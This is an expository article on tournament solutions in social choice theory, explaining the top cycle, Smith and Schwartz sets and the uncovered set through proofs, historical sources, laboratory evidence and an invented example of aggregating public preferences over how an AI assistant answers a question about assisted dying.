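# Choosing when majority preferences cycle: the top cycle, uncovered set, Banks set, minimal covering set and bipartisan set

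## Majority cycles and what a tournament solution does

A tournament solution is a rule for choosing among several options using only which option a majority prefers in each pair. Such rules belong to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. Majority preferences can form a cycle, in which more people prefer x to y than the reverse, more prefer y to z, and more prefer z to x. A cycle can leave no option that beats all the others, so the group needs another way to decide which options remain acceptable. The name comes from sport, where a round-robin tournament also produces a list of who beat whom. The best-known tournament solutions are the top cycle, the uncovered set, the Banks set, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set. Each selects one or more options.

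Most of this theory was developed for committees and elections. A newer use is in training AI models, which companies steer by asking people to compare pairs of responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when those people truly disagree about what a good response is, fitting one score to all their judgments amounts to aggregating preferences. Many developers also reduce the judgments on each pair to a majority vote before training, and tournament solutions take these pairwise majority votes as input.

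### How consistent people produce a cycle

An option x *beats* y when more people prefer x to y than y to x. An option that beats every other option is a *Condorcet winner*, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French advocate of pairwise majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates, A to D. Only six voters put C first, while eight put A first and seven put B first. Yet C beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7, so C is the Condorcet winner.

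Condorcet also noticed that there may be no such option. In his paradox of 1785, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* presents it, one third of a group ranks x first, then y, then z. Another third ranks them y, z, x, and the last third z, x, y. The first and last thirds prefer x to y, the first and second prefer y to z, and the second and last prefer z to x. Each person's ranking is orderly, but the majority preferences form a loop because a different coalition wins each comparison. A chain of majority wins that returns to its start is called a *majority cycle*.

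In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the economist Kenneth Arrow described three voters choosing between courses of action such as disarmament, cold war and hot war. A majority prefers disarmament to cold war, a majority prefers cold war to hot war, and a majority prefers hot war to disarmament. If the voters follow the majority in each comparison, their final choice depends on which comparison they make last.

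The three majorities in a three-way cycle cannot all exceed two thirds. Each voter's ranking agrees with at most two of the cycle's three wins, since agreeing with all three would mean ranking an alternative above itself. Average support for the three wins is therefore at most two thirds. In Condorcet's example, each majority is exactly two thirds. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026) use the two-thirds limit in *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* to study which patterns small committees can produce.

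### Any pattern of wins can occur

A *tournament* is a set of options together with a record of which option in each pair beats the other, with no ties. If an odd number of people each rank all the options strictly, their majority preferences form a tournament. McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that every tournament can arise from the majority preferences of some group of people with consistent rankings.

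The proof is a recipe for building the group. Take any pair in which x is supposed to beat y, and add two voters:

- The first ranks x, then y, then all the remaining options in some order.
- The second ranks the remaining options in the opposite order, then x, then y.

Two voters can give x a lead of two votes over y and cancel out on every other pair. Both rank x above y, but the first puts x and y above the other options while the second puts them below, and the two rank the other options in opposite orders. For example, to make a beat b among five options, the two rankings could be a, b, c, d, e and e, d, c, a, b. With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each needs two such voters, so n(n − 1) voters are enough to produce any pattern of majority wins, or 20 for five options. Every win is by two votes, so adding one more voter with any ranking makes the total odd without changing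 any result.

Stearns, and later Erdős and Moser, reduced the number of voters needed to produce every majority pattern on n options to the order of n/log n. That number still grows with n, so a committee of fixed size cannot produce every pattern once there are enough options. Three voters can produce every pattern on up to seven options but miss one on eight. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) used a computer search to establish that five voters first miss a pattern somewhere from 13 to 22 options. Thousands of voters choosing among a dozen options can produce any pattern, so nobody can rule one out in advance.

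Deciding each pair by a rule other than simple majority does not do much to avoid cycles either. Kalai's *Social Indeterminacy* (2004) extended McGarvey's theorem to a wide class of voting rules that treat options alike and never count added support against an option, provided no individual has too much voting power. These theorems show what can happen, and McGarvey's proof uses unrealistic voters. How often real electorates produce cycles is an empirical question.

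### An invented example: five ways to answer one question

In this invented example, a user asks an AI assistant for its own view on assisted dying. The assistant has five options, a to e, and three equally large groups of the public rank them differently. From best to worst, the first group's ranking is a, b, c, d, e. The second group's is d, a, e, b, c, and the third group's is c, e, b, d, a.

| Option | What the assistant does | Beats | Loses to |
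|---|---|---|---|
| a | Sets out the main positions without a verdict | b, c, e | d |
| b | First asks what lies behind the question | c, d | a, e |
| c | Declines | d, e | a, b |
| d | Gives a verdict with reasons | a, e | b, c |
| e | Points to outside sources | b | a, c, d |

Every win is by two groups to one. For example, the first and second groups prefer a to b, and the third prefers b to a. All three rankings are plausible. People in the second group want a substantive answer, preferably a verdict but otherwise a survey of the positions. People in the third would rather the assistant not answer, but if it must, they prefer an open opinion to a neutral survey.

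Option a has the most wins but is not a Condorcet winner, because d beats it. One cycle runs through all five options: a beats c, c beats e, e beats b, b beats d, and d beats a. Some of these options also form shorter cycles, such as a beats b, b beats d, and d beats a. *Tournament Solutions* (Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, 2016), a standard survey of the field, contains the same pattern of wins without the assistant and the public.

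### What a tournament solution is, and why it may not finish the job

A *tournament solution* takes any tournament and returns a non-empty set of its options, called the *choice set*. It depends only on which options beat which, so renaming the options renames the choice set in the same way. One tournament solution is a *refinement* of another if its choice set is always contained in the other's.

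This definition is permissive. Brandt and colleagues do not require a rule to pick a Condorcet winner when there is one, and the rule that always returns every option qualifies. The interesting rules do discard options, but there is a limit on what any of them can discard, even with only three options.

Suppose x, y and z are the only alternatives, and x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. If we rename x as y, y as z and z as x, the three wins become y over z, z over x and x over y. These are the same wins as before, so the rule must return the same set. The renaming must also apply to the set itself, so if it contains x it must contain y, if y then z, and if z then x. Since the choice set cannot be empty, it contains all three.

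Every tournament solution therefore returns all three options in a pure three-option cycle. If only a, b and d were available to the assistant, no rule of this kind could choose between surveying the positions, asking a question and giving a verdict. Better data on the size of the majorities would not help, because the groups' rankings of those three options are a, b, d; d, a, b; and b, d, a, which is Condorcet's paradox again. No method that treats people equally and options equally can choose one of the three, even if it uses the full rankings. Tournament solutions can therefore narrow a choice, but making the final selection may require something else.

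In the full menu of five, a beats three options and e beats only one. No renaming of the kind just described is possible, so a rule has some basis for distinguishing between the options.

### Four tests for comparing rules

Since many rules fit the definition, theorists compare them by the conditions they meet.

A rule is *monotonic* if a chosen option stays chosen when it wins more comparisons and nothing else changes. Suppose a rule's chosen options include c (declining), and enough people then come to prefer c to b that c beats b as well. A monotonic rule still chooses c, because it never drops an option for becoming more popular. Brandt and colleagues consider monotonicity one of the weakest conceivable conditions of its kind, so failing it counts heavily against a rule.

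A rule is *stable* when it picks a set from each of two menus exactly when it picks that set from the two menus combined. Say one menu is a, b, c, d and the other is a, b, d, e. If a stable rule returns a, b and d from both, it must return a, b and d from all five options. Conversely, removing rejected options must not change the choice. This condition is demanding, and a rule that picks the options with the most wins breaks it. From all five options, that rule returns a alone, with three wins. If we remove c, which the rule rejected, a and d have two wins each and the rule returns both. Whether giving a verdict (d) is acceptable then depends on whether declining (c) was on the menu, even though the rule rejects declining when it is available.

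The third test concerns near-duplicates. A set of options is a group of similar options if every option outside it either beats all the members or loses to all of them. A *composition-consistent* rule chooses the best members of the best groups, so duplicates cannot change which groups win. Suppose that option a in the cycle of a, b and d is split into two wordings of the same survey, a1 and a2. Both wordings beat b and lose to d, and a1 beats a2. The three groups still form a cycle, so all three win, and a composition-consistent rule that follows the majority when only two options are left returns a1, b and d. A rule that counts wins returns only a1 and d, which have two wins each, and excludes b, which has one, only because a was split.

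Composition-consistency limits how decisive a rule can be. Brandt and colleagues describe a tournament in which three options form a cycle, all three beat a fourth, the fourth beats a fifth, and the fifth beats the first three. If we treat the first three as one group, the group and the other two options also form a cycle, so by symmetry all of them survive. The three options within the group survive for the same reason, so a composition-consistent rule has to return all five.

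Finally, an option is *Pareto-dominated* when there is another option that everyone prefers to it. In the election with 21 voters, all 21 rank B above D, so D is Pareto-dominated and electing it seems hard to justify. None of the assistant's five options is Pareto-dominated, because in every comparison at least one group prefers each option. Avoiding Pareto-dominated options is especially difficult for tournament solutions, because a tournament records a unanimous win and a one-vote win in the same way. A rule can only exclude these options if it can detect them from the pattern of wins.

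Counting the tests a rule passes is a poor way to score it, because a useless rule can pass all but one. The rule that returns every option is monotonic, stable and composition-consistent, and fails only the last test, but it never narrows the choice.

### Why ignore the size of a majority?

Throwing away the numbers looks wasteful, and the case for it begins with two options. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only method that meets four conditions:

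- It gives an answer for every possible combination of votes.
- It treats all voters equally.
- It treats both options equally.
- It responds positively to support: if an option is winning or tied and some voters switch to it, it wins outright.

Suppose n people favour y, a larger number n + k favour x, and y nevertheless wins or ties. If k of x's supporters switch to y, then y must win outright by the fourth condition. But this is the original situation with the two sides exchanged, with n people for x and n + k for y. The smaller side won or tied before, so x must win or tie now, which contradicts y's outright win. If the two sides are equal in number, equal treatment forces a tie.

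Familiar alternatives to majority rule each break one of May's conditions. Weighted votes treat voters unequally. A two-thirds requirement for change favours the status quo, and a two-thirds requirement on both sides leaves ties that a single extra vote does not break. Under May's conditions, a majority of 51 to 49 settles the choice between two options just as a majority of 99 to 1 does. Brandt and colleagues add that almost all common voting rules agree with majority rule when there are only two options. They take this as a sign that a majority for one option over another expresses something basic about the group's preferences.

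Arrow observed that a rational chooser's pick from any menu follows from what that chooser would pick from each pair, so one might try to build a group's choice from pairs as well. But Arrow derived this from the assumption that the chooser has a consistent ranking, and a group caught in a cycle has none. His remark therefore motivates working from pairs, but it cannot show that the direction of each win is all the information a group should use. May's theorem cannot show this either, because it covers only one pair at a time.

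Another, more practical reason comes from training data for AI models, where different people often judge different pairs. The size of each majority then depends partly on who happened to judge that pair, and a clear majority's direction is likely to be less sensitive to this than its exact size.

A cycle with uneven margins shows most clearly what a rule loses by ignoring them. Suppose that among 100 people x beats y by 80 to 20, y beats z by 65 to 35, and z beats x by 51 to 49. Most people would say that x has the best claim, since its only defeat is by two votes. A tournament solution ignores these margins and must return all three. Holliday and Pacuit (2023), in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*, strengthened May's conditions, chiefly by requiring that new supporters cannot harm an option and that losing newcomers cannot spoil its victory. They found that with three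 options the choice must then come from those whose worst defeat is narrowest, here x. Condorcet apparently resolved three-way cycles the same way. The result is a problem for anyone who cites May's theorem as a reason to ignore margins, since one natural extension of the theorem makes the choice depend on them.

But margins do not always narrow the choice further. In the assistant example, every win is two to one and every option loses at least once, so all five options have equally narrow worst defeats and Holliday and Pacuit's rule selects all of them. Any narrowing there has to come from the pattern of wins.

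## The top cycle, or Smith set

When no single option beats all the others, there may still be a group of options that each beat every option outside the group. The top cycle, which many voting theorists call the Smith set, is the smallest such group. It is a cautious rule because it rejects an option only if every option it keeps beats that option.

A non-empty set of options is *dominant* if every option in it beats every option outside it. The whole menu is always dominant, since nothing lies outside it, and a Condorcet winner is a dominant set by itself. Suppose the assistant in the assisted-dying example cannot ask what lies behind the question, so b is off the menu. Then a beats c, c beats d, d beats a, and all three beat e. The set of a, c and d is dominant, but no smaller set is, because at least one option left out would beat one that was kept.

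There is always exactly one smallest dominant set, because for any two dominant sets, one contains the other. *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* (Brandt and Lederer, 2021) gives a short proof. If neither set contained the other, the first would have a member x missing from the second, and the second would have a member y missing from the first. Then x and y would have to beat each other, which is impossible.

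### The same set, defined by chains of wins

Equivalently, the top cycle is the set of options from which a chain of majority wins leads to every other option. On the menu without b, a beats c and c beats d, so a chain leads from a to d even though d beats a directly. Option e beats nothing on that menu, so no chain starts from it.

To show that the definitions agree, we first show that an option outside the smallest dominant set cannot reach any option inside it. A chain from outside to inside would need a step where an outsider beats an insider, and no outsider does.

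Now take an option x in the smallest dominant set, and let R be x together with everything it reaches. Suppose R is not the whole menu. No member of R beats a leftover option, since x would then reach that option too. Without ties, every leftover option therefore beats every member of R, so the leftovers form a dominant set. The smallest dominant set lies inside every other dominant set, so it would lie among the leftovers. But x belongs to it and is not a leftover. So R is the whole menu, and x reaches everything.

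When all five of the assistant's options are available, the cycle a, c, e, b, d, a passes through every option. Each option can therefore reach any other by following the cycle, so all five are in the top cycle. Even e (pointing to outside sources) is included, though it beats only b. Since the top cycle rules out none of the options, it doesn't help the assistant's developers choose among them.

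The top cycle is named after loops in majority preference. Miller (2015) explains in *Complexities of Majority Voting* that when there is no Condorcet winner, the top cycle has at least three options, and some cycle runs through all of them.

### Computing it

Every option in the top cycle has more wins than any option outside it. The insider beats all the outsiders, while an outsider can beat only other outsiders. The options with the most wins are therefore certain to belong, and a simple procedure finds the rest:

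1. Start with the options that have the most wins.
2. Add every option that beats something already in the set.
3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing to add.

Every option added belongs to the top cycle, because only a member can beat another member. When the additions stop, every option in the set beats everything outside it, so the set is dominant and contains the whole top cycle. For the assistant, the procedure starts with a, which has three wins. Option d joins because it beats a, then b and c join because they beat d, and e joins because it beats b.

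The computer needs to look up which options beat a given option only once, when that option enters the set. The running time therefore grows in proportion to the number of results in the table (linear time), which is 4,950 for 100 options.

Collecting those results may take far more work than processing them, especially if people have to judge every pair. *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (2016) gives a method that needs many fewer comparisons when the top cycle is known in advance to have at most k members. For a fixed k, the number of comparisons grows roughly as n log n for n options, whereas the number of pairs grows as n². Savings are possible because a member can lose only to other members, of which there are at most k − 1. An option that has lost k times therefore cannot be a member and needs no further comparisons.

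### Origins

Several people developed the idea of the top cycle independently. Miller credits the economist Benjamin Ward with first stating it explicitly, in the early 1960s, and finds it implicit in Duncan Black's 1958 book on committees and elections.

In *A Note on Condorcet Sets*, Good (1971) took the options to be political platforms and developed C. J. Goetz's suggestion to look for a set whose members all beat everything outside it. Good pointed out that more than one set can meet this condition. If P beats Q and R, and Q beats R, then P alone qualifies, and so do P and Q together. Good solved the problem by also requiring that no part of the set beats the rest of it.

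Good's proof that such a set always exists has a gap. It removes options that beat nothing, one at a time, but this procedure cannot start on one of Good's examples, where one three-way cycle ranks above another and every option beats something. The theorem is still true, because the whole menu is dominant and a finite menu must therefore have a smallest dominant set.

The name "Smith set" comes from John H. Smith, who in 1973 studied ways of turning individual rankings into a collective ranking for electorates of any size. He required that the members of any dominant set rank above everyone else. In 1977, Peter Fishburn narrowed this condition to the smallest dominant set. Thomas Schwartz had meanwhile proposed a related set, which differs from the top cycle only when there are ties.

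### Bordes's argument for the top cycle

In 1976 Georges Bordes showed that the top cycle follows from a consistency condition on choices from different menus. If a rule accepts x from a menu that contains y, and accepts y from a larger menu that includes everything in the first, then it must also accept x from the larger menu. The rationale is that choosing x when y was available shows x to be at least as good as y, so if y is good enough to be accepted, x must be too. Anyone who chooses according to a consistent ranking meets this condition.

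The top cycle is the most selective rule that follows the majority when only two options are available and meets Bordes's condition. Suppose x beats y. Any such rule accepts x from the pair, so if it accepts y from a larger menu containing both, it must also accept x. Its choice set therefore contains every available option that beats one of its members. This makes the set dominant, so it contains the top cycle.

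The top cycle meets the condition. Suppose x is in the top cycle of the smaller menu and y is in the top cycle of the larger one. Then x reaches y, and y reaches everything in the larger menu, so x does too.

The argument depends on Bordes's condition, which is less convincing for a group with cyclic preferences than for a person with a ranking. In the assistant example, a rule that accepts a must also accept d, accepting d requires accepting b and c, and accepting b requires accepting e. Each step looks reasonable, but e, the last option to enter, loses to three of the other four. Anyone who wants to exclude e while following the majority on pairs has to give up the condition.

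### A survivor that everyone likes less than another option

The standard objection to the top cycle is that it can contain Pareto-dominated options. Miller gives an example with three voters and four options, here w, x, y and z:

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| First | w, x, y, z |
| Second | x, y, z, w |
| Third | y, z, w, x |

All three voters prefer y to z. But w beats x, x beats y, y beats z, and z beats w, so all four options are in the top cycle.

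A committee could end up with z even though every member prefers y to z. Suppose its members vote sincerely on x against y, then on the winner against w, and then on the winner of that vote against z. The first and second voters vote for x over y, the first and third for w over x, and the second and third for z over w.

Sequences of this kind can produce any member of the top cycle. For each member, there is a chain that starts with it and runs through all the options, with each option defeating the next. A chair who presents the options in the reverse order makes that member win. For example, the chain e, b, d, a, c lets the chair have the assistant point to outside sources, which is option e. The chair presents the options in the order c, a, d, b, e, so a defeats c, d defeats a, b defeats d, and e defeats b. An option outside the top cycle can never win if the sequence includes every option,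 because once a member is ahead, only another member can defeat it. Membership in the top cycle therefore shows that an option could win under some order of voting, which is weak evidence that the group should choose it.

The objection's importance depends partly on how often such cases occur. Fishburn (1974), in *Paradoxes of voting*, examined sequential votes in which every voter prefers the same other option to the winner. Simulations with randomly generated rankings suggested that the extreme forms of this paradox are very unlikely in practice. Brandt and Lederer consider the defect tolerable because unanimous preferences become rarer as the number of voters grows. They add that most real elections have a Condorcet winner, who is then the only member of the top cycle.

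These are good reasons not to expect the exact paradox in a large electorate, but an almost unanimous version is nearly as bad. If 33 people with the same ranking replace each of the three voters, and two more people join with any rankings, the majority results stay the same, because the closest were 66 to 33 before the two joined. At least 99 of the 101 people prefer y to z, yet z is still in the top cycle. The frequency of Condorcet winners is also a weak defence, since the group needs a tournament solution only when there isn't one.

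Some kinds of choice also routinely produce large top cycles. In *Majoritarian Assignment Rules*, Brandt, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied choices among the possible ways to assign n houses to n people, one each. They proved that with five or more people, the top cycle contains one assignment, two, all but two, all but one, or all of them. Five people have 120 possible assignments, so the top cycle contains either one or two of them or at least 118. If any two people disagree about which of two houses is better, at least six assignments give each of them the one they like less, and swapping would help both and harm nobody. A top cycle of 118 or more must include some of these six. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) proved that when options vary along several issues, one majority cycle can generally be expected to include virtually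 all of them.

One fix is to remove the Pareto-dominated options first and then take the top cycle of the rest. In the three-voter example, this removes z and leaves w, x and y, which form a cycle. This method requires the voters' rankings as well as the pairwise majority results, and it does not remove z in the 101-voter example if even one voter prefers z to y. The uncovered set can remove z in both examples using only the majority results.

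### What a majority can object to

The main defence of the top cycle is that no majority prefers a rejected option to an accepted one. It is the smallest set with this property. If the assistant's developers accepted a, b, c and d but rejected e, the second and third groups could object that they prefer e to b. But this objection is not strong, because majorities prefer each of a, c and d to e, and all three are available.

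*The Condorcet set*, a paper on majority voting over connected questions, gives a second partial defence of the top cycle. A ranking is admissible if no other ranking agrees with the majority on all the same pairs and on at least one more. The options at the top of some admissible ranking are exactly the members of the top cycle. But admissibility is a weak requirement. For the assistant, the ranking e, b, d, a, c is admissible because any ranking that keeps its four consecutive wins must put the options in the same order. Yet it agrees with only five of the ten majority results, while the first group's ranking, a, b, c, d, e, agrees with eight.

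A more practical advantage is that options outside the top cycle cannot affect the result. If one is withdrawn, the members still beat all the remaining outsiders, and no smaller set becomes dominant. Changing how outsiders compare with one another also makes no difference. On the menu without b, the top cycle is a, c and d whether or not the assistant can point to outside sources.

This independence holds only for options that stay outside the top cycle. If b returns to the menu, it enters the top cycle, and so does e, because e beats b. Pointing to sources (e) then becomes acceptable, although nobody has changed their mind about it.

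Independence from outsiders makes the Smith set useful as a first filter for other voting methods. Consider the rule that picks the option whose worst defeat is narrowest. Holliday and Pacuit's conditions support it for three options, but with four it can select an option that loses to all the others. Suppose 40 voters rank s, p, q, r, another 35 rank q, r, p, s, and the last 25 rank r, p, q, s. Then p beats q by 65 to 35, q beats r by 75 to 25, and r beats p by 60 to 40. All three beat s by 60 to 40. The rule selects both p and s, because the worst defeat of each is 60 to 40. If the voters first restrict the choice to the Smith set, which is p, q and r, the same rule selects p alone.

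Good noticed that a group can also make the filter more cautious by requiring more than a bare majority. For example, it might keep the smallest set whose members each beat every outsider with at least 60 percent of the vote. Raising the threshold can enlarge the set but never shrink it, so a group that distrusts narrow results can avoid excluding alternatives because of them.

### Ties

Two options can tie when the number of voters is even or when some voters are indifferent between options. The definition of the Smith set stays the same, so each member must still strictly beat every outsider. An option now belongs to the set if it can reach every other option through a chain of wins or ties.

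The Schwartz set is defined using only wins, not ties. An option belongs to it if it has a chain of wins to every option that has a chain of wins to it. The Schwartz set always lies inside the Smith set, and can be smaller only when there are ties. In a 1986 book, Schwartz named the Smith set GETCHA and the Schwartz set GOCHA.

Suppose x beats y, y beats z, and x ties with z. The Smith set contains all three, because z must be included when x does not strictly beat it, and y must then be included because it beats z. The Schwartz set contains only x, the one option that nothing beats, which seems the better answer. However, the Schwartz set fails the stability test, because withdrawing the rejected option y leaves x and z tied and changes the choice to both of them. The Smith set passes the test by keeping all three options.

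## The uncovered set

The uncovered set is stricter than the top cycle, which keeps all five of the assistant's options. An option x *covers* y when x beats y and everything that y beats. The uncovered set consists of the options that no other option covers.

In the assistant example, a covers e because it beats both e and b, the only option e beats. This is the only case of covering. To cover d, for example, an option would have to beat d, a and e, but only b and c beat d, and both lose to a. The uncovered set is therefore a, b, c and d, so the assistant may survey the positions, ask a question, decline or give a verdict, but may not simply point to sources.

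Peter Fishburn proposed the uncovered set in 1977 and Nicholas Miller in 1980. In *Uncovered Sets*, Duggan (2011) traces the underlying idea to Gillies's 1959 work on cooperative games, in which coalitions bargain over what they can win together.

### Why some option always survives

Covering cannot form a cycle, even when majority preferences do. Suppose x covers y and y covers z. Since y beats z, and x beats everything y beats, x beats z. Similarly, y beats everything z beats, so x does too. Therefore x covers z, and covering is transitive. A cycle would then make some option cover itself, which is impossible because no option beats itself.

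Every covered option is covered by at least one uncovered option. To see why, suppose we start from a covered option and repeatedly move to one that covers the current option. Because there are finitely many options and covering has no cycles, we must eventually reach an uncovered option. Covering is transitive, so this option covers the one we started from.

The options with the most wins are always in the uncovered set, because an option that covered one of them would have all the same wins plus a win over the covered option.

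### Reaching every option in two steps

An option x is uncovered exactly when, for every other option y, either x beats y or x beats some z that beats y. If x does not beat y, then y beats x, because there are no ties. In that case, y fails to cover x exactly when x beats some option z that y does not beat. This z cannot be y, because x does not beat y, so z beats y.

Option c, for instance, loses to a and b, but it beats d, which beats a, and e, which beats b. Option e cannot reach a within two steps, because its only win is over b, and b loses to a. Members of the top cycle need only a chain of wins, of any length, to every other option, so the uncovered set always lies inside the top cycle.

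The two-step condition lets us find the uncovered options by matrix multiplication. The majority results form a matrix M, with a 1 in row x and column y if x beats y and a 0 otherwise. The entry of M² in row x and column y is the number of options z such that x beats z and z beats y. Each cell in the table below gives the entry from M, followed by the entry from M².

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
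| **a** | – | 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 | 0 + 2 | 1 + 1 |
| **b** | 0 + 1 | – | 1 + 0 | 1 + 1 | 0 + 2 |
| **c** | 0 + 1 | 0 + 1 | – | 1 + 0 | 1 + 1 |
| **d** | 1 + 0 | 0 + 2 | 0 + 1 | – | 1 + 1 |
| **e** | 0 + 0 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 1 | – |

The entry for b and e is 0 + 2 because b loses to e but beats both c and d, which beat e. An option is uncovered if no cell in its row adds up to zero. Only row e has such a cell, in the column for a. Ordinary matrix multiplication takes about n³ steps for n options, or a million steps when n is 100, and the fastest known methods take roughly n^2.4.

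### An argument from combining menus

The two-step condition also leads to a justification of the rule, which Hervé Moulin found in 1986. As *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* (2018) states it, the uncovered set is the most selective tournament solution that satisfies expansion and picks only the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Expansion requires that an option chosen from each of two menus also be chosen from the two combined.

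Any rule that meets these conditions chooses every uncovered option. If an uncovered option x beats y, the rule chooses x from the menu of x and y. If y beats x, then x beats some z that beats y, so the three form a cycle and the rule must choose all of them. Combining these menus, one for each y, gives the full menu, so by expansion the rule chooses x there too. The uncovered set itself satisfies expansion, because an option that reaches everything on each of two menus within two steps also does so on the combined menu.

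Expansion's weak point is the three-option cycle. A rule chooses c from the menu of b, c and e only because the cycle gives no basis for preferring any of the three. Under expansion, this choice still supports c on the full menu as much as an outright win would.

### Excluding every option that might be Pareto-dominated

If everyone prefers x to y, the uncovered set excludes y, though the top cycle may include it. In that case x beats y, and x also beats any z that y beats, because everyone who prefers y to z also prefers x to z. Hence x covers y.

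In the earlier example with three voters and options w, x, y and z, everyone prefers y to z. Option z beats only w, and y beats w too, so y covers z and the uncovered set is w, x and y. The version with 101 voters has the same majority results, so the rule removes z there as well.

The more surprising result is the converse: a tournament solution that ever keeps a covered option will sometimes return a Pareto-dominated one. Imagine a different public with three equal groups, whose rankings are:

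- d, a, e, b, c
- a, c, e, b, d
- b, c, d, a, e

This public produces the same ten majority results as the original one, but all three of its groups prefer a to e. A tournament solution depends only on the majority results, so it returns the same set for both publics. If it keeps e for the original public, it also keeps e for this one, where e is Pareto-dominated.

The same argument works for every covered option. Suppose x covers y. McGarvey's recipe, which adds two voters at a time, can produce the required majority results while every voter ranks x above y. For a pair that includes neither x nor y, his two voters work if both place x just above y. Any other option z either beats both x and y, loses to both, or loses to x and beats y. Two voters can then rank the three in the order zxy, xyz or xzy, respectively. One voter puts the three at the top of the ranking and the other puts them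 at the bottom, and the two list the remaining options in opposite orders so that all other comparisons cancel out. The remaining case, in which y beats z and z beats x, can't occur because x covers y.

*A note on the McKelvey uncovered set and Pareto optimality* proves a stronger version, in which a single group of voters makes every covered option Pareto-dominated and no uncovered option Pareto-dominated. A tournament solution therefore never returns a Pareto-dominated option if and only if it refines the uncovered set. The theorem lets the number of voters vary. The note describes a majority pattern that three voters can produce, but at least five are needed to produce it with the covered option Pareto-dominated.

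This is a strong reason for anyone who has only the majority results to stay within the uncovered set. It is weaker for someone who also has the rankings and can check whether a preference is unanimous. In the original example, the preference for a over e is not unanimous, because the third group ranks e second and a last. The case against e then rests on covering itself, which means that a beats e and does at least as well as e against every other option. That is a reasonable ground for preferring a, but it may not be enough for people who care about the third group's strong dislike of a.

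### Do real committees end up there?

Miller and McKelvey also defended the uncovered set as a prediction about politics. Suppose two parties each announce a platform and the majority chooses between them. If x covers y, a party has no reason to announce y, because x does at least as well against every platform the other party might choose. It does better if the other party announces y (a win instead of a tie) or x (a tie instead of a loss). For instance, a party planning to run on e should run on a instead.

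Miller proved that two parties that care only about winning office will choose uncovered platforms. McKelvey conjectured in 1986 that the same holds when platforms are points in a space with several policy dimensions. Duggan reports that Banks, Duggan and Le Breton confirmed this in 2002 for any equilibrium of the standard model. However, Duggan and Jackson later found that parties may choose covered platforms when voters act strategically.

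Miller made a similar argument about committees that vote on proposals one after another. A chair could make e win with the order c, a, d, b, e if voters backed the option they preferred at each vote. But voters who look ahead see that if a wins the first vote, it will lose to d, which will then survive to the end. The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between c and d, and c wins. Miller showed that voters who look ahead always end up choosing an uncovered option under this procedure. In *The Uncovered Set in Spatial Voting Games*, Feld, Grofman and colleagues report research suggesting that most reasonable procedures lead to the uncovered set, whether or not voters look ahead. That cannot hold for every procedure, since the chair's order makes e win when voters do not look ahead.

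The first laboratory evidence on the uncovered set came from reanalysing old experiments. In 1978 Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott had committees choose points on a plane and compared the results with 16 theories. None predicted well, but the outcomes clustered, and Fiorina and Plott wondered whether an undiscovered theory might explain them. *A Theory Waiting to Be Discovered and Used* (Bianco, Lynch and colleagues, 2006) reanalysed these and other classic experiments. In one of Fiorina and Plott's series, 12 of 15 committees had chosen a point inside the uncovered set, and a thirteenth had come very close (Bianco, Kam and colleagues, 2017, *The uncovered set and its applications*).

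Bianco, Lynch and colleagues then ran 103 sessions of their own, reported in *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule* (2008). Each participant had an assigned ideal point on a plane and earned less the farther the committee's final choice was from it. Voting began from a point that was worse for everyone than some other point. A randomly selected participant proposed a new point, and the group voted on whether to accept it and then on whether to stop. Committees of five used computers and could exchange anonymous messages, while groups of 35 used paper and could communicate little or not at all. Each group size was tested with two arrangements of ideal points, chosen so that the uncovered set lay in different places.

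| Committee | Sessions | Inside the uncovered set | Inside or within one grid step | Not Pareto-dominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people, first arrangement | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Five people, second arrangement | 28 | 17 | 21 | 26 |
| 35 people, first arrangement | 25 | 10 | 16 | 25 |
| 35 people, second arrangement | 22 | 10 | 13 | 22 |

Of the 103 outcomes, 65 were inside the uncovered set and 78 were inside or very close to it. The paper's summary that outcomes "overwhelmingly lie in or near the uncovered set" is generous to the prediction for the groups of 35, fewer than half of which ended inside. But outcomes inside the set are stronger evidence for the prediction when the set is small. In the second arrangement for five people, the uncovered set took up only 18 percent of the area that was not Pareto-dominated, yet 17 of 28 committees ended there.

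Since the uncovered set lies near the middle of people's ideal points, any theory that predicts central outcomes might have done as well. In *Predicting majority rule*, Bower-Bir, Bianco and colleagues (2015) tested one such rival, the "strong point", the point that the smallest area of other points can beat. They divided the plane into quarters around it. If only distance from the strong point mattered, each quarter should have contained about a quarter of the outcomes. Instead, quarters containing more of the uncovered set also contained more outcomes.

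A more serious objection is that participants may care about more than their own earnings. *Prosociality in Majority Decisions* (Sauermann 2021) varied how fair the available outcomes were while keeping the uncovered set in the same place, and the results strongly favoured concern for others as an explanation. If people value fairness, their real preferences differ from the assigned ones, and the real uncovered set may differ too. The results therefore challenge calculating the uncovered set from each person's payments, but they do not show that committees ignore covering.

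Evidence from legislatures supports the same conclusion as the laboratory tests but is harder to interpret, because researchers must estimate what the legislators wanted. Bianco, Kam and colleagues describe a 1974 education bill in the US Senate that combined federal funding with school busing. The Democratic leadership's version was far more liberal than the estimated uncovered set, and a series of amendments moved the bill into that set. Even a perfect prediction of where bargaining leads would not establish whether a group ought to accept the outcome.

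### Applying the rule to its own result

The argument about parties can be repeated on the uncovered set. Once both parties know that neither will offer e, they have a reason to drop c as well. Among a, b, c and d, option c beats only d, while b beats both c and d, so b covers c. Applying the rule a second time therefore leaves a, b and d. These form a cycle, so a third application removes nothing.

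On the full menu, c is uncovered only because it beats e, which beats b. Although e is covered, whether the assistant may decline (c) depends on whether e is on the menu. The uncovered set therefore fails the stability test.

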